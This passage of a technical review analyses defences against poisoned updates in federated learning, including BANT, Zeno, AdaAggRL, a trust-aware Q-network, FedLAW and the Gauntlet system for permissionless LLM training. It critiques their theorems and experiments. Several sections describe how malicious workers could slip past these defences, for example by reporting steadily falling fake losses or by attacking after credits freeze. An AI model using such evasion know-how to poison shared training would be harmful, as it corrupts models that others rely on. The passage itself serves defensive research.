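3. It takes the step x − γ·Σωᵢ·gᵢ, but includes only workers with a positive θᵢ in this round.

The last condition limits what a worker can do with trust it has earned. Worker C would lose all its influence in round 7, as soon as its update raised the loss on the scoring set. Molodtsov and colleagues added the condition because memory alone lets malicious workers keep their weight during an attack.

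But the condition also brings back some of the noise that memory was supposed to remove. In the example, BANT would ignore honest worker A in rounds 2, 5, 7 and 10, and it would admit B in rounds 2, 6 and 9. Because BANT also replaces negative scores with zero, B's bad rounds can't offset its lucky ones. If A and B were the only workers and both started with half the trust, B would still have 34% of it after round 10, whereas its score under ByGARS++ would be clearly negative.

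The server doesn't redistribute the trust of the workers it leaves out, so the step gets shorter when many updates fail the test. This is cautious, but it may slow down training even when there is no attack.

### What the guarantee covers

BANT's main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- At least one worker is honest in every round. The set of malicious workers may change, and they may know everything the other workers compute.
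- The trial function is convex and its curvature is at most L.
- An honest worker's gradient is right on average for its own data, with variance at most σ².
- Honest workers have similar data. The squared distance between a worker's true gradient and the overall gradient ∇f is at most δ₁ + δ₂‖∇f‖², with δ₂ no larger than 1/12.
- The step size γ is at most 1/(13L).

After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is then at most

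4nD/(βGγT) + 6Lγσ² + 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N)

where D is the initial gap between the trial function and its minimum, G is the number of honest workers and n is the number of all workers. Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The second depends on the step size, the third on how uneven the data are, and the fourth on the size of the scoring set.

For a convex loss, a mixture of updates lowers the loss by at least the weighted average of the reductions from each update alone. Since the current round supplies a share β of each trust score, this average is at least β/n times the sum of the positive scores, which gives the factor n/(βG).

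The bound is tightest at β = 1, when there is no memory. It accounts for the drawback of memory but not the benefit of averaging out noise, so the support for using memory in BANT comes from experiments.

Zeno's theorem lacks the last term because of the flaw in its proof, which Molodtsov and colleagues also point out. Their error term ζ(N) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. But this estimate leaves out factors that grow with the number of parameters, so it is of little use for a network with millions of parameters and 500 scoring samples.

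### Variants of BANT

AutoBANT drops the separate scores. In each round it looks for the credits that minimize the trial function after the combined step, much as MeritFed does. Its guarantee doesn't require a convex loss, and the factor 4n/(βG) falls to 4, a fivefold improvement with ten workers, four of them honest, and β = 0.5. The noise term is also divided by G. But the guarantee adds an error of 4δ/γ, where δ is how far the server's solution falls short of the best one.

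SimBANT compares predictions instead of losses. The server applies a worker's update to the model, runs the updated model on the scoring data and measures how similar its outputs are to a reference. For the heart recordings, the reference is the output of a model that the server itself trained. For CIFAR-10, it is the correct labels.

Molodtsov and colleagues also adapt their methods to three common ways of training:

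- Adam and similar optimisers rescale the step for each parameter, using a running record of its past gradients. The server applies the same rescaling to each update before testing it, so it scores the step that the model would really take.
- With local steps, workers communicate less often, but the guarantee gets weaker in proportion to the number of steps between messages.
- With partial participation, only some of the workers take part in each round. The server assigns trust among those present, and the guarantee depends on the smallest number of honest workers in any round.

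### Results against Zeno and other rules

The main experiment trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, 500 scoring samples and β = 0.5. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, with the number of malicious workers in brackets. In the "negative average" attack, the malicious workers send the honest workers' average multiplied by −0.5.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels (5) | Reversed gradients (6) | Random gradients (5) | Negative average (7) | Small deviations (4) |
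|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with Adam | 90.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Zeno | 91.0 | 15.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| BANT | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 72.5 | 85.6 |
| AutoBANT | 90.6 | 88.4 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 66.6 | 88.2 |
| SimBANT | 90.9 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 62.3 | 87.8 |

BANT loses about four points without an attack and very little more under most attacks. Zeno's failure is less informative than it looks because the researchers set it to drop only three workers when four to seven were malicious.

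Even that doesn't explain why plain averaging reached 83.2% and Zeno only 10.0% when five of the ten workers sent the negative average. Zeno must have dropped mostly honest workers to do so much worse than no defence. Its length penalty may be the cause. The paper's table of settings lists ρ = 0.005, which is above the workers' learning rate of 0.003, although the text gives ρ as 0.0005. With the higher value, a noisy honest gradient could easily rank below a short malicious one.

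A second experiment used heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records, and 100 scoring samples from a public dataset. This time Molodtsov and colleagues varied the number b of workers that Zeno drops. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for detecting atrial fibrillation.

| Rule | Flipped labels (3) | Random gradients (3) | Negative average (4) | Small deviations (2) |
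|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno, b = 2 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.091 |
| Zeno, b = 3 | 0.753 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.717 |
| Zeno, b = 4 | 0.619 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.705 |
| BANT | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.770 |

With b = 3, Zeno is close to BANT and beats it in one column, so BANT's main advantage is that nobody has to guess b. In the last column, which has two malicious workers, Zeno failed with b = 2, although a correct ranking would have removed both. Dropping a third worker fixed the problem, so at least one malicious worker had probably been ranked above the bottom two.

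Memory seems to help when the scoring set is small. BANT and SimBANT trained stably with only 100 scoring samples on CIFAR-10, but AutoBANT broke down at 100 and was unstable up to 200. AutoBANT optimizes its credits from scratch in each round, so it can overfit them to a few samples. To stabilize it, Molodtsov and colleagues mixed in the previous round's credits, which gave it a short memory.

More computation didn't reliably help AutoBANT either. Under small deviations, its accuracy rose from 56.5% with 15 optimisation steps per round to 83.3% with 60, then fell to 71.5% with 75 as it began to rely on a single worker. In the main comparison, its accuracy was 88.2% with what appears to be the same 75-step setting, so differences of several points between these methods may be due to chance.

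The order changed when the workers had very different mixes of classes. BANT's accuracy swung widely from round to round, while AutoBANT and SimBANT rose smoothly to between 85% and 88%. This is probably because BANT tests each update alone. An honest worker with mostly pictures of cats and dogs may send an update that raises the loss on a balanced scoring set but would be useful in combination with others. AutoBANT can detect this because it tests mixtures of updates.

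All these results measure the final model. The paper reports that AutoBANT gives malicious workers small, nonzero credits, but it includes no precision or recall for any of the methods.

### Trusting the loss that a worker reports

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no scoring set. Each worker sends its own training loss with its update, and the server computes the relative change from the previous report, |ℓ − ℓ′|/(ℓ′ + ε), where ℓ is the current reported loss, ℓ′ is the previous one, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

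The server flags a worker if this change is above an upper threshold. It also flags a worker whose change is below a lower threshold while its loss is still high, because that worker may not be training. Each flag sets the worker's counter to M, and each round without a new flag reduces the counter by one. The server gives the worker's update less weight until the counter reaches zero.

In the test, five workers, one of them malicious, trained for 20 rounds on unevenly distributed MNIST data. The malicious worker manipulated its reported loss. Final accuracy was 0.84 with the detector and 0.41 with plain federated averaging.

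The second figure is puzzling because plain averaging doesn't use the reported losses, so a false report can't harm the model by itself. Either the malicious worker's updates were also harmful or something else reduced the accuracy, but Bhaskar and colleagues describe the attack only as a manipulation of the loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the detector would handle a worker that sends a bad update with a normal-looking report.

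The method doesn't prevent such a report. A malicious worker could claim a loss of 2.30, then 2.07, then 1.86, a steady fall of 10% per round, and escape detection as long as 10% lies between the two thresholds. It could also train honestly, report the true loss and then send a different update. The counter doesn't help, because it starts only after a worker is flagged. The server would need the worker's data to check a report, or a scoring set of its own to judge the update without that data.

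## Learned aggregation in federated learning: AdaAggRL, a trust-tracking Q-network and FedLAW

Three newer systems learn how to weight workers in federated learning. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes AdaAggRL, which estimates each worker's data and uses a reinforcement-learning policy to evaluate the result. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) trains a network to raise or lower the trust assigned to each worker. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, which optimises the workers' weights together with the model, without reinforcement learning.

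| | AdaAggRL | Trust-aware Q-network | FedLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Four similarity values per worker, from reconstructed data | Direction, size and usefulness of each update, plus a running belief | Gradients and losses that the workers report |
| Decision | How much each similarity counts, and a cut-off | Increase, reduce or hold a worker's trust | The credits themselves |
| Training signal | Fall in the training loss | Accuracy, backdoor success and correct treatment of known attackers | The workers' reported losses, weighted by credit |
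| What the server needs | A simulated training environment and a pre-trained image network | A scoring set, and simulated attackers to learn from | No data during a round, but validation data for tuning |

### AdaAggRL: reconstructing the workers' data

An honest worker trains on the same data in every round, whereas an attacker's updates need not match any real dataset. The server can't see the data, but it can make a rough guess through gradient inversion, a technique that searches for inputs that would produce a given gradient. For each worker, the server in AdaAggRL does the following:

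1. It estimates the worker's gradient from the change in the parameters and the learning rate.
2. It starts with random images and labels and adjusts them until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the worker's. A penalty discourages noisy images.
3. It runs the reconstructed images through a pre-trained network that turns each one into a list of features.
4. It compares these features with those from the worker's earlier rounds and with the average over all participating workers.

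The server compares data using the maximum mean discrepancy d, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when they have the same distribution. It converts d into a similarity, 2·cos(tanh(d/2)) − 1, which is 1 at d = 0, 0.79 at d = 1 and about 0.08 for very large distances. Each worker gets three similarities: between its current and past data, between its current data and the average, and between its past data and the average. A fourth value, the cosine between the reconstructed gradient and the real one, measures the quality of the reconstruction.

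Wang and colleagues plotted the first of these similarities on MNIST under four attacks. It stayed high and steady for honest workers but followed no pattern for malicious ones. They saw the same in language tasks.

However, a malicious worker can also have stable data. A worker that flips its labels trains on the same mislabeled data every round, and since the features come only from the images, real pictures with wrong labels might go undetected. None of the four attacks in the plots is plain label flipping. The average includes the malicious workers too, so it is unreliable when they are in the majority. Comparing a worker with its own past avoids that problem.

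The bigger problem is privacy, because the server tries to reconstruct the data that federated learning is meant to keep from it. The method also can't work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

### What AdaAggRL's policy decides

The policy sets the credits indirectly. In each round it takes the four values for every worker as input and outputs five numbers: four weights that sum to 1 (one for each kind of value) and a cut-off b between 0 and 1. The server computes every worker's weighted score, rescales the scores and drops every worker whose score is at most b times the highest.

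Suppose the weights are 0.1 for reconstruction quality, 0.5 for similarity to the worker's own past and 0.2 for each of the other two, and b is 0.7. A worker with values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, in that order, scores 0.925. Another with 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55 scores 0.57. If the rescaling preserves ratios, the second worker's score is 62% of the first's, which is below b, so the second worker gets no credit.

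The server also keeps a counter h for each worker. It adds one when it drops the worker and subtracts one when the worker passes, but h never goes below zero. The server divides the worker's credit by λ^h. With λ = 2, a worker that fails five times and then passes has h = 4 and gets a sixteenth of its normal credit. A worker that alternates between failing and passing returns to h = 0 after every pass.

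The reward is the fall in the overall training loss from one round to the next. A real server can't compute that loss because it is an average over the workers' private data, so the policy is trained in a simulated environment with malicious workers. Training uses TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for choosing continuous values. While GAAvernor can learn to favour particular workers, this policy applies the same five numbers to every worker and learns which evidence to rely on. That should help when workers change roles, provided the simulated attackers resemble the real ones.

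Wang and colleagues tested AdaAggRL on four datasets and report more stable accuracy than with existing defences. Their tests include a reinforcement learning attack by Li, Sun and Zheng. The attacker uses the server's model updates to approximate the training data, builds a simulator from that data and trains in it until it finds false updates that do a lot of damage. This works well against Krum or the median because each is a fixed rule that the attacker can train against. A trained policy is harder to copy, but it is also fixed once its training ends, so the hardest attacker to defend against would be one trained against that policy.

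The reconstruction takes time. A round on CIFAR-10 took 7.2 seconds with AdaAggRL, 3.5 with the median and 8.7 with Krum.

### Treating honesty as a hidden state

Palit starts from the fact that a server can't observe whether a worker is honest and has to infer it from imperfect signs. The standard model for such problems in reinforcement learning is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the agent acts on a belief, a probability that it revises as evidence comes in.

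The server computes three signals from each update: how well its direction agrees with the global model, how far its length is from the median length, and how much it changes the model's accuracy on a scoring set. The third closely resembles the loss-decrease score. A weighted combination of the three gives an anomaly score A.

Bayes' rule then updates the belief. With made-up numbers, suppose that 20% of workers are malicious, and that an update looks anomalous with probability 0.6 if its sender is malicious and 0.2 if its sender is honest. After one anomalous update, the probability that the worker is malicious is

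0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12/0.28 = 43%

A second anomalous update raises the probability that the worker is malicious to 69%. Honest workers send normal-looking updates twice as often as malicious ones (0.8 against 0.4), so a normal-looking third update lowers the probability to 53%, and the worker is still more likely to be malicious than honest.

This calculation assumes that a worker's honesty never changes. In the experiments, the program assigns malicious roles each round according to a vulnerability score, so a worker's role may change while the server's belief still reflects the previous role. A full model would include the probability of this change, but Palit's update formula doesn't.

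Each worker also has a trust score between zero and one, which starts at one and scales the worker's credit. After each round the server multiplies it by

1 − 0.3·A + 0.2·C

where C measures the quality of the worker's contribution. A worker with A = 0.8 and C = 0.1 loses 22% of its trust per round and is down to 0.29 after five rounds. Oddly, this formula includes neither the belief nor the network's decision. The pseudo-code instead has a function that turns both into a trust score, but the paper doesn't define it.

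### What the network chooses and how it learns

A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Here the actions are to increase a worker's trust, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed the action plus 0.9 times the highest estimate for the next state. Early in training, the network often chooses actions at random to explore.

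The reward adds the model's accuracy to a measure of how well the network penalised malicious workers. It then subtracts half of a penalty for cutting honest workers' trust and half of the backdoor's success rate. Computing the reward requires knowing which workers are malicious and what the backdoor looks like, so the network can only learn in a simulation. Unlike GAAvernor, Palit's network is rewarded for correctly identifying malicious workers.

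Palit cites secure aggregation as one reason for the hidden-state view, but all three signs require the individual updates. The tests imitate secure aggregation by removing one or two signs, but even the most restricted version measures the direction of each worker's update, which a server that sees only the sum couldn't do.

### Did the Q-network separate the workers?

The main experiment compared the network with three other ways of choosing actions. Linear Q-learning replaces the network with a weighted sum, policy gradient adjusts the action probabilities directly, and the random controller chooses actions without using the evidence. Ten workers trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds. Five took part in each round, and one of the five was malicious. That worker planted a backdoor by adding a small mark to a tenth of its images and labelling all the marked images as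 one class.

The last column of the table is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious worker ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. All values are averages over five runs.

| Controller | Accuracy | Backdoor success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 61.5% | 41.4% | 0.531 |
| Linear Q-learning | 16.0% | 30.4% | 0.573 |
| Policy gradient | 15.9% | 26.9% | 0.506 |
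| Random | 16.3% | 36.1% | 0.512 |

The Q-network trained by far the best model but ranked the workers hardly better than chance. Its ROC-AUC was 0.019 higher than the random controller's, which is well within the variation between runs (the standard deviation was about 0.05 for both). Linear Q-learning had the highest ROC-AUC, but its model was almost useless.

The low accuracy of the other three controllers is strange because a backdoor is supposed to leave ordinary accuracy intact. Even a server with no defence should do much better than 16%, so the controllers themselves must have damaged the training. One possible cause is the aggregation formula, which multiplies the workers' contributions by their trust without rescaling the resulting weights to sum to one. If the contributions are whole parameter vectors, a controller that lowers every worker's trust shrinks the model in every round.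 The Q-network may have been more accurate because it interfered less. Without a run of plain averaging for comparison, we can't tell whether it did better than no defence.

The paper contradicts itself on this point. The appendix text describes the Q-network as quickly pushing some workers to low trust and linear Q-learning as treating workers almost alike. The caption of the corresponding figure describes the reverse, with the Q-network "relatively uniform" and linear Q-learning forming clear high and low bands. The caption fits the ROC-AUC values better. In ByGARS, nearly equal scores also gave good accuracy under small deviations.

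The published exploration schedule is also hard to reconcile with the results. The share of random actions falls linearly from 100% to 1% over 5,000 steps. If each decision about a participating worker counts as a step, a run has only 250 steps, and the network would still choose 95% of its actions at random in the last round. Since the random controller did so badly, either the network was trained beforehand or a step means something else.

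In a separate baseline experiment, the ranking got worse over time, whereas it should improve if evidence accumulates as intended. The average ROC-AUC fell from 0.73 in round 1 to 0.63 in round 10 and 0.50 in round 50, while backdoor success rose from 1% to 43%. With one malicious worker in a group of five, a single round's value is very noisy, but there is no sign of improvement. Palit interprets the ROC-AUC as a measure of separation within one round and credits the good accuracy to beliefs that build up over many rounds. Plots from one run show the beliefs moving apart early, but the paper reports no detection rate for them.

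Two further tests varied the evidence and the data:

- With all three signs, the ROC-AUC was 0.55 and backdoor success 42.8%. Without the scoring set, the figures were 0.48 and 45.4%, and with direction alone they were 0.48 and 47.0%. Accuracy stayed at about 62% throughout.
- When the workers' data were very uneven, accuracy was 46.5%, backdoor success 61.1% and the ROC-AUC 0.58. With nearly even data, the figures were 67.1%, 44.2% and 0.51. The model improved while the ranking moved closer to chance.

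The little separation in the first test seems to come from the scoring set, and removing that set does not change accuracy. The experiments therefore support using the Q-network to avoid ruining the model, but not to find attackers.

### FedLAW: optimising the credits with the model

FedLAW treats the workers' credits as additional parameters of the training problem. If Vᵢ is worker i's update, wᵢ its credit, fᵢ the loss on its own data and γ the step size, the server looks for the credits that minimise

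Σwᵢ·fᵢ(x − γ·ΣwⱼVⱼ)

This is the average loss after the step, and the credits appear in both the step and the average. A group of workers scores well if the step they jointly propose lowers their own losses. The credits must add up to one, no credit may exceed a cap t, and at most s workers may have nonzero credit. Without the cap, the server could give all the credit to the worker with the lowest loss.

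For a short step, the expression is roughly Σwᵢ·fᵢ(x) − γ‖V̄‖², where V̄ is the weighted average of the updates. The squared length can be split up as

‖V̄‖² = Σwᵢ‖Vᵢ‖² − ½·ΣΣwᵢwⱼ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

(The paper gives this identity with the sign reversed and without the factor ½.) FedLAW therefore favours workers that report low losses and send updates that are long and close to one another. Clipping the updates to a maximum length limits the benefit of sending long ones.

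One round works as follows:

1. The workers send their gradients, and the server takes a trial step with the old credits.
2. It sends the trial model to the workers, which return their losses f̃ᵢ and gradients at that point. Ṽ is the average of these new gradients, weighted by the old credits.
3. It changes each credit to wᵢ + β·(γ⟨Vᵢ, Ṽ⟩ − f̃ᵢ), where β sets how fast credits move.
4. It keeps the s highest credits, sets the rest to zero and moves those it kept to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.
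5. It goes back to the original model and takes the real step with the new credits.

ByGARS uses a similar inner product, but with the gradient on a scoring set in place of Ṽ. FedLAW needs no scoring set during a round because the workers supply the reference, but it does need an honest majority. Its main theorem requires 2b + 2 ≤ n for b malicious workers out of n, which is almost exactly Krum's condition.

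Suppose five workers have the loss x²/2, the model is at x = 2, and γ is 0.1. Four workers send the true gradient of 2, and the fifth sends −2. With equal credits, the trial step leads to x = 1.88, where every worker's loss is 1.77, and Ṽ is 1.13. The inner-product term is then 0.23 for the honest workers and −0.23 for the malicious one. With s = 4, the server drops the malicious worker in the first round. If three of the five had sent −2, the signs would be reversed and the server would drop the honest workers first.

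The fifth worker can save itself by falsely reporting a loss about 0.45 (26%) lower than the others. At the step size of 0.01 used in the experiments, the inner product counts for less, so a reported loss 2.4% lower would be enough in this example.

Parsa and colleagues tested a lie of this kind on MNIST. Of 200 workers, 80 sent nearly reversed gradients and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The mean credit of these 80 workers started at about 0.005 and fell below 0.0001 within about 28 rounds, compared with 22 when they didn't lie. The researchers argue that an ordinary outlier test easily catches larger lies. In this test at least, the direction of the updates affected credit more than the false reports did. A version of the algorithm that relies only on reported losses was slower to exclude workers with reversed gradients, because these workers report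 normal losses.

The theorem adds little assurance for these experiments. It bounds the distance between the expected aggregate and the true gradient, but the bound is at least √(2bε/γ), where ε measures how much honest workers' expected losses differ. Parsa and colleagues measured an average ε of 0.04 on MNIST with 40% malicious workers. With b = 80 and γ = 0.01, the bound is then at least 25. The theorem guarantees a useful direction only if the true gradient is longer than the bound, which would be unusual in such a small network.

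### FedLAW's detection rates

Parsa and colleagues counted a worker as flagged if its credit was at most 0.0001, whereas equal credits for 200 workers would be 0.005 each. They varied the share of malicious workers from 10% to 40% and used a parameter q to vary how unevenly the data was distributed. Each of the ten classes has a group of 20 workers, and each picture goes to its class's group with probability q and otherwise to one of the other groups. At q = 0.9, most workers hold mainly pictures from one class.

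The tests cover four attacks, two of which are standard: flipped labels and reversed gradients. In the "backdoor" attack, workers paste a black square onto their pictures and give them random labels. In the double attack, half of the malicious workers reverse their gradients in round 2 and the other half send noisy parameters in round 5.

Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 in percent, averaged over five runs. The first table is for MNIST.

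| Attack | q | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.6 | 98.2 / 100 / 99.0 | 96.3 / 100 / 98.0 | 99.0 / 100 / 99.5 | 99.0 / 99.8 / 99.4 |
| Flipped labels | 0.9 | 97.2 / 100 / 98.6 | 97.0 / 97.5 / 97.2 | 96.3 / 96.6 / 96.5 | 92.1 / 94.8 / 93.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 0.6 | 91.3 / 93.0 / 92.1 | 91.3 / 91.7 / 91.5 | 82.4 / 82.3 / 82.4 | 88.0 / 87.4 / 87.7 |
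| Reversed gradients | 0.9 | 70.7 / 85.7 / 77.4 | 82.5 / 82.5 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 83.3 | 89.9 / 90.4 / 90.2 |
| Backdoor | 0.6 | 90.0 / 100 / 94.7 | 97.0 / 100 / 98.5 | 98.0 / 100 / 99.0 | 97.9 / 100 / 98.9 |
| Backdoor | 0.9 | 91.5 / 100 / 95.4 | 95.9 / 100 / 97.9 | 98.8 / 100 / 99.4 | 99.7 / 100 / 99.8 |
| Double | 0.6 | 69.6 / 70.7 / 70.1 | 80.7 / 80.0 / 80.3 | 82.5 / 82.5 / 82.5 | 87.4 / 87.4 / 87.4 |
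| Double | 0.9 | 69.7 / 69.7 / 69.7 | 75.6 / 75.0 / 75.3 | 80.4 / 80.4 / 80.4 | 80.4 / 81.0 / 80.7 |

The second table is for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | q | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0.6 | 96.4 / 100 / 97.9 | 95.9 / 100 / 97.7 | 97.1 / 100 / 98.4 | 97.6 / 100 / 98.7 |
| Flipped labels | 0.9 | 94.8 / 93.9 / 94.4 | 93.2 / 96.5 / 94.7 | 93.7 / 98.7 / 96.0 | 95.4 / 95.0 / 95.2 |
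| Reversed gradients | 0.6 | 96.8 / 100 / 98.1 | 96.3 / 100 / 98.0 | 97.5 / 100 / 98.7 | 95.6 / 97.3 / 96.4 |
| Reversed gradients | 0.9 | 90.1 / 99.0 / 93.9 | 94.3 / 98.5 / 96.3 | 96.9 / 99.7 / 98.2 | 99.7 / 99.7 / 99.7 |
| Backdoor | 0.6 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96.3 / 100 / 97.9 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 / 98.3 |
| Backdoor | 0.9 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 / 98.1 | 97.2 / 100 / 98.5 | 96.6 / 100 / 98.1 |
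| Double | 0.6 | 68.1 / 99.0 / 80.7 | 82.6 / 96.0 / 88.7 | 85.6 / 90.9 / 88.1 | 85.5 / 89.7 / 87.5 |
| Double | 0.9 | 76.4 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 77.6 / 82.3 / 79.9 | 84.8 / 88.8 / 86.7 | 84.8 / 89.9 / 87.2 |

Flagging the right number of workers at random would give a precision and recall of 10% to 40%, so FedLAW clearly separates malicious workers from honest ones in all 64 settings. It found every backdoor worker and at least 93.9% of those with flipped labels. Reversed gradients were harder to detect on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and the double attack was the hardest overall.

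More uneven data had no consistent effect. On MNIST with reversed gradients, raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered F1 from 92.1% to 77.4% with 10% malicious workers but raised it slightly with 40%. F1 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points in one of these settings, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

### What made detection easier

The parameter choices helped FedLAW in the same way as the choice of K helped GAAvernor. Parsa and colleagues set s to the true number of honest workers, so the server always takes all credit from at least b workers, where b is the number of malicious ones. They set the cap to 1/(s − 10), so at least s − 10 workers must keep some credit. The server thus flags between b and b + 10 workers, whatever the evidence. With 20 malicious workers, a server that finds them all can't have a precision below 67%. In six of the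 64 settings, average precision is slightly higher than recall, which these values of s should rule out, so the program probably differed a little from the description. When the number of honest workers is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest starting with s = n and lowering it gradually, but the two tables don't include tests of that method.

Many of the attackers also had high losses, which FedLAW penalises directly, so those that reported their losses truthfully were easy to find. No model can predict random labels, so a worker in the backdoor attack has a loss of around 2.3, the level of guessing among ten classes, unless the model memorises its pictures. Workers with flipped labels also have high losses on a model that is learning the correct ones. The test with false reports used reversed gradients, which the inner product detects anyway. A worker that trains on false labels and reports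 a normal loss would be a harder test.

Parsa and colleagues filled one class's group with malicious workers before moving on to the next. With 10% malicious workers, all 20 attackers are in one group, which has no honest workers. The researchers chose this arrangement because it makes attacks more damaging to the model. But it also means that FedLAW may be detecting attackers partly by their unusual data, in which case it might also flag an honest worker with the same rare data.

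FedLAW may also benefit from the timing of the attacks in the tables, which all begin early. It updates the credits only in the first 20 rounds, since they barely change afterwards, and freezes them for the remaining 180 rounds on MNIST or 380 on CIFAR-10. A worker that waited until round 21 to attack would keep its credit to the end. Parsa and colleagues mention refreshing the credits periodically to deal with late attacks, which would require extra communication.

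### Accuracy compared with identification

The detection tables leave out one attack from the accuracy tests, small deviations. The next table compares detection and accuracy results on MNIST with q = 0.6 and 40% malicious workers.

| Attack | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, FedLAW | Recall, FedLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 77.7% | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| Reversed gradients | 10.0% | 91.6% | 87.4% |
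| Backdoor | 89.9% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Double | 85.7% | 92.3% | 87.4% |
| Small deviations | 90.2% | 86.9% | not reported |

FedLAW found all of the malicious workers in one of the first four rows and missed about ten out of 80 in two others, but its accuracy is nearly the same in all four, so the misses can't be inferred from accuracy. Plain averaging, which identifies no malicious workers, comes within three points of FedLAW's accuracy under the backdoor attack.

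Under small deviations, FedLAW did worse than plain averaging in all eight combinations of q and malicious share on CIFAR-10. The gap was almost five points at q = 0.9 with 40% malicious workers (28.3% against 33.0%). FedLAW should have done at least as well as averaging if it had removed the right workers, so it probably dropped honest ones instead. The colluding workers all send the same vector, close to the honest average, and FedLAW favors such agreement, as Krum does. Its recall under this attack might be below chance, so the missing row in the detection tables is an important gap.

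### Does reinforcement learning improve the separation?

A reinforcement learning agent that maximises reward over many rounds could in principle accept a slightly worse step now to learn more about a suspected worker. FedLAW can't make that trade because it minimises only the current round's loss. The agent could also learn how attackers respond to losing credit.

The available detection results don't show such a benefit. In Palit's experiments, the agent was rewarded for penalising the right workers, but it ranked workers only about as well as a random controller. With AdaAggRL, the plotted similarities between a worker's current and past data already differ between honest and malicious workers before the policy makes any decision. The policy can improve on these similarities only by choosing four weights and a cut-off that apply to all workers. Comparing its ranking with one that uses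 the same similarities but sets each weight to a quarter would measure the policy's contribution.

FedLAW's high detection rates show that a method can separate malicious workers from honest ones well without reinforcement learning, at least when the attackers are in the minority and fairly conspicuous. They don't show that direct optimisation is better, because FedLAW had the true number of attackers and the workers' own loss reports, and its attackers mostly poisoned everything they sent. The Q-network in Palit's experiment had neither the number nor the reports, and the attacker altered only a tenth of its pictures. A fair comparison would test an agent and an optimiser with the same evidence and attacks, including small deviations, and have each flag the same number of workers.

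## Gauntlet: scoring anonymous contributors to language-model training

Most of the methods covered so far test every update in every round, on a server whose operator has some idea who the workers are. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system for training large language models on an open network where anyone may register as a worker without an identity check. The network pays workers in a cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates appear to be. Validators, the machines that score the updates, can test only a few workers per round.

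### What payment changes

Lidin and colleagues ran Gauntlet on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI-related work in its own token, TAO. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and rules for rewarding workers. TAO had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

A paid worker has more reason to seek a good score with little computation than to wreck the model. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), five of the 30 workers training a small image classifier were free-riders that sent zeros, random noise or old updates. One version of the payment rule gave the same reward to every update that scored above a fixed threshold. Late in training, random noise regularly passed the threshold and earned as much as honest work.

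Payment also encourages workers to do more than the instructions require. Earlier verification systems check whether a worker carried out exactly the prescribed computation, so they can't accommodate one that trained on twice as much data. Gauntlet is meant to reward that worker. Departing from the instructions is therefore not a sign of malice here, and Gauntlet ranks workers by usefulness rather than trying to sort them into honest and malicious ones.

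One round works as follows:

1. The workers train on their data and upload compressed updates to cloud storage within a short time window.
2. A validator runs cheap checks on many of the workers.
3. It picks a few workers at random and measures how far each one's update lowers the loss, once on data assigned to that worker and once on other data.
4. It revises the records of the workers it has tested and computes everyone's final score.
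5. The workers download the updates of the top scorers, combine them and apply the result to their own copies of the model.

### The LossScore

For an update Δ and a batch of text D, the validator computes

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where θ stands for the current parameters, L for the loss and β for the size of the trial step. This is Zeno's score without the penalty for long updates.

Lidin and colleagues recommend a trial step size β below the learning rate used in real training, because a single worker's update is noisier than an average of many. With larger trial steps, more scores were negative and the ranking of the workers was less consistent.

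The validator also replaces every entry of the update with its sign before the trial step, since the real step uses signs too. Multiplying an update by 1,000 doesn't change any of its signs, so it doesn't change the LossScore either. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often get poor loss scores, but that can't be true of an update whose only fault is that its entries are too large. Protection against such updates has to come from the aggregation, which rescales each worker's update to length one before averaging.

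### Ratings built from ranks

LossScores vary a lot from round to round, even for a worker that does the same thing every time. This is a problem when the validator tests different workers in different rounds. Suppose worker A is always slightly better than worker B. In one round A would score 0.030 and B 0.025, and in the next A would score 0.006 and B 0.005. If the validator tests B in the first round and A in the second, B looks about four times as good as A.

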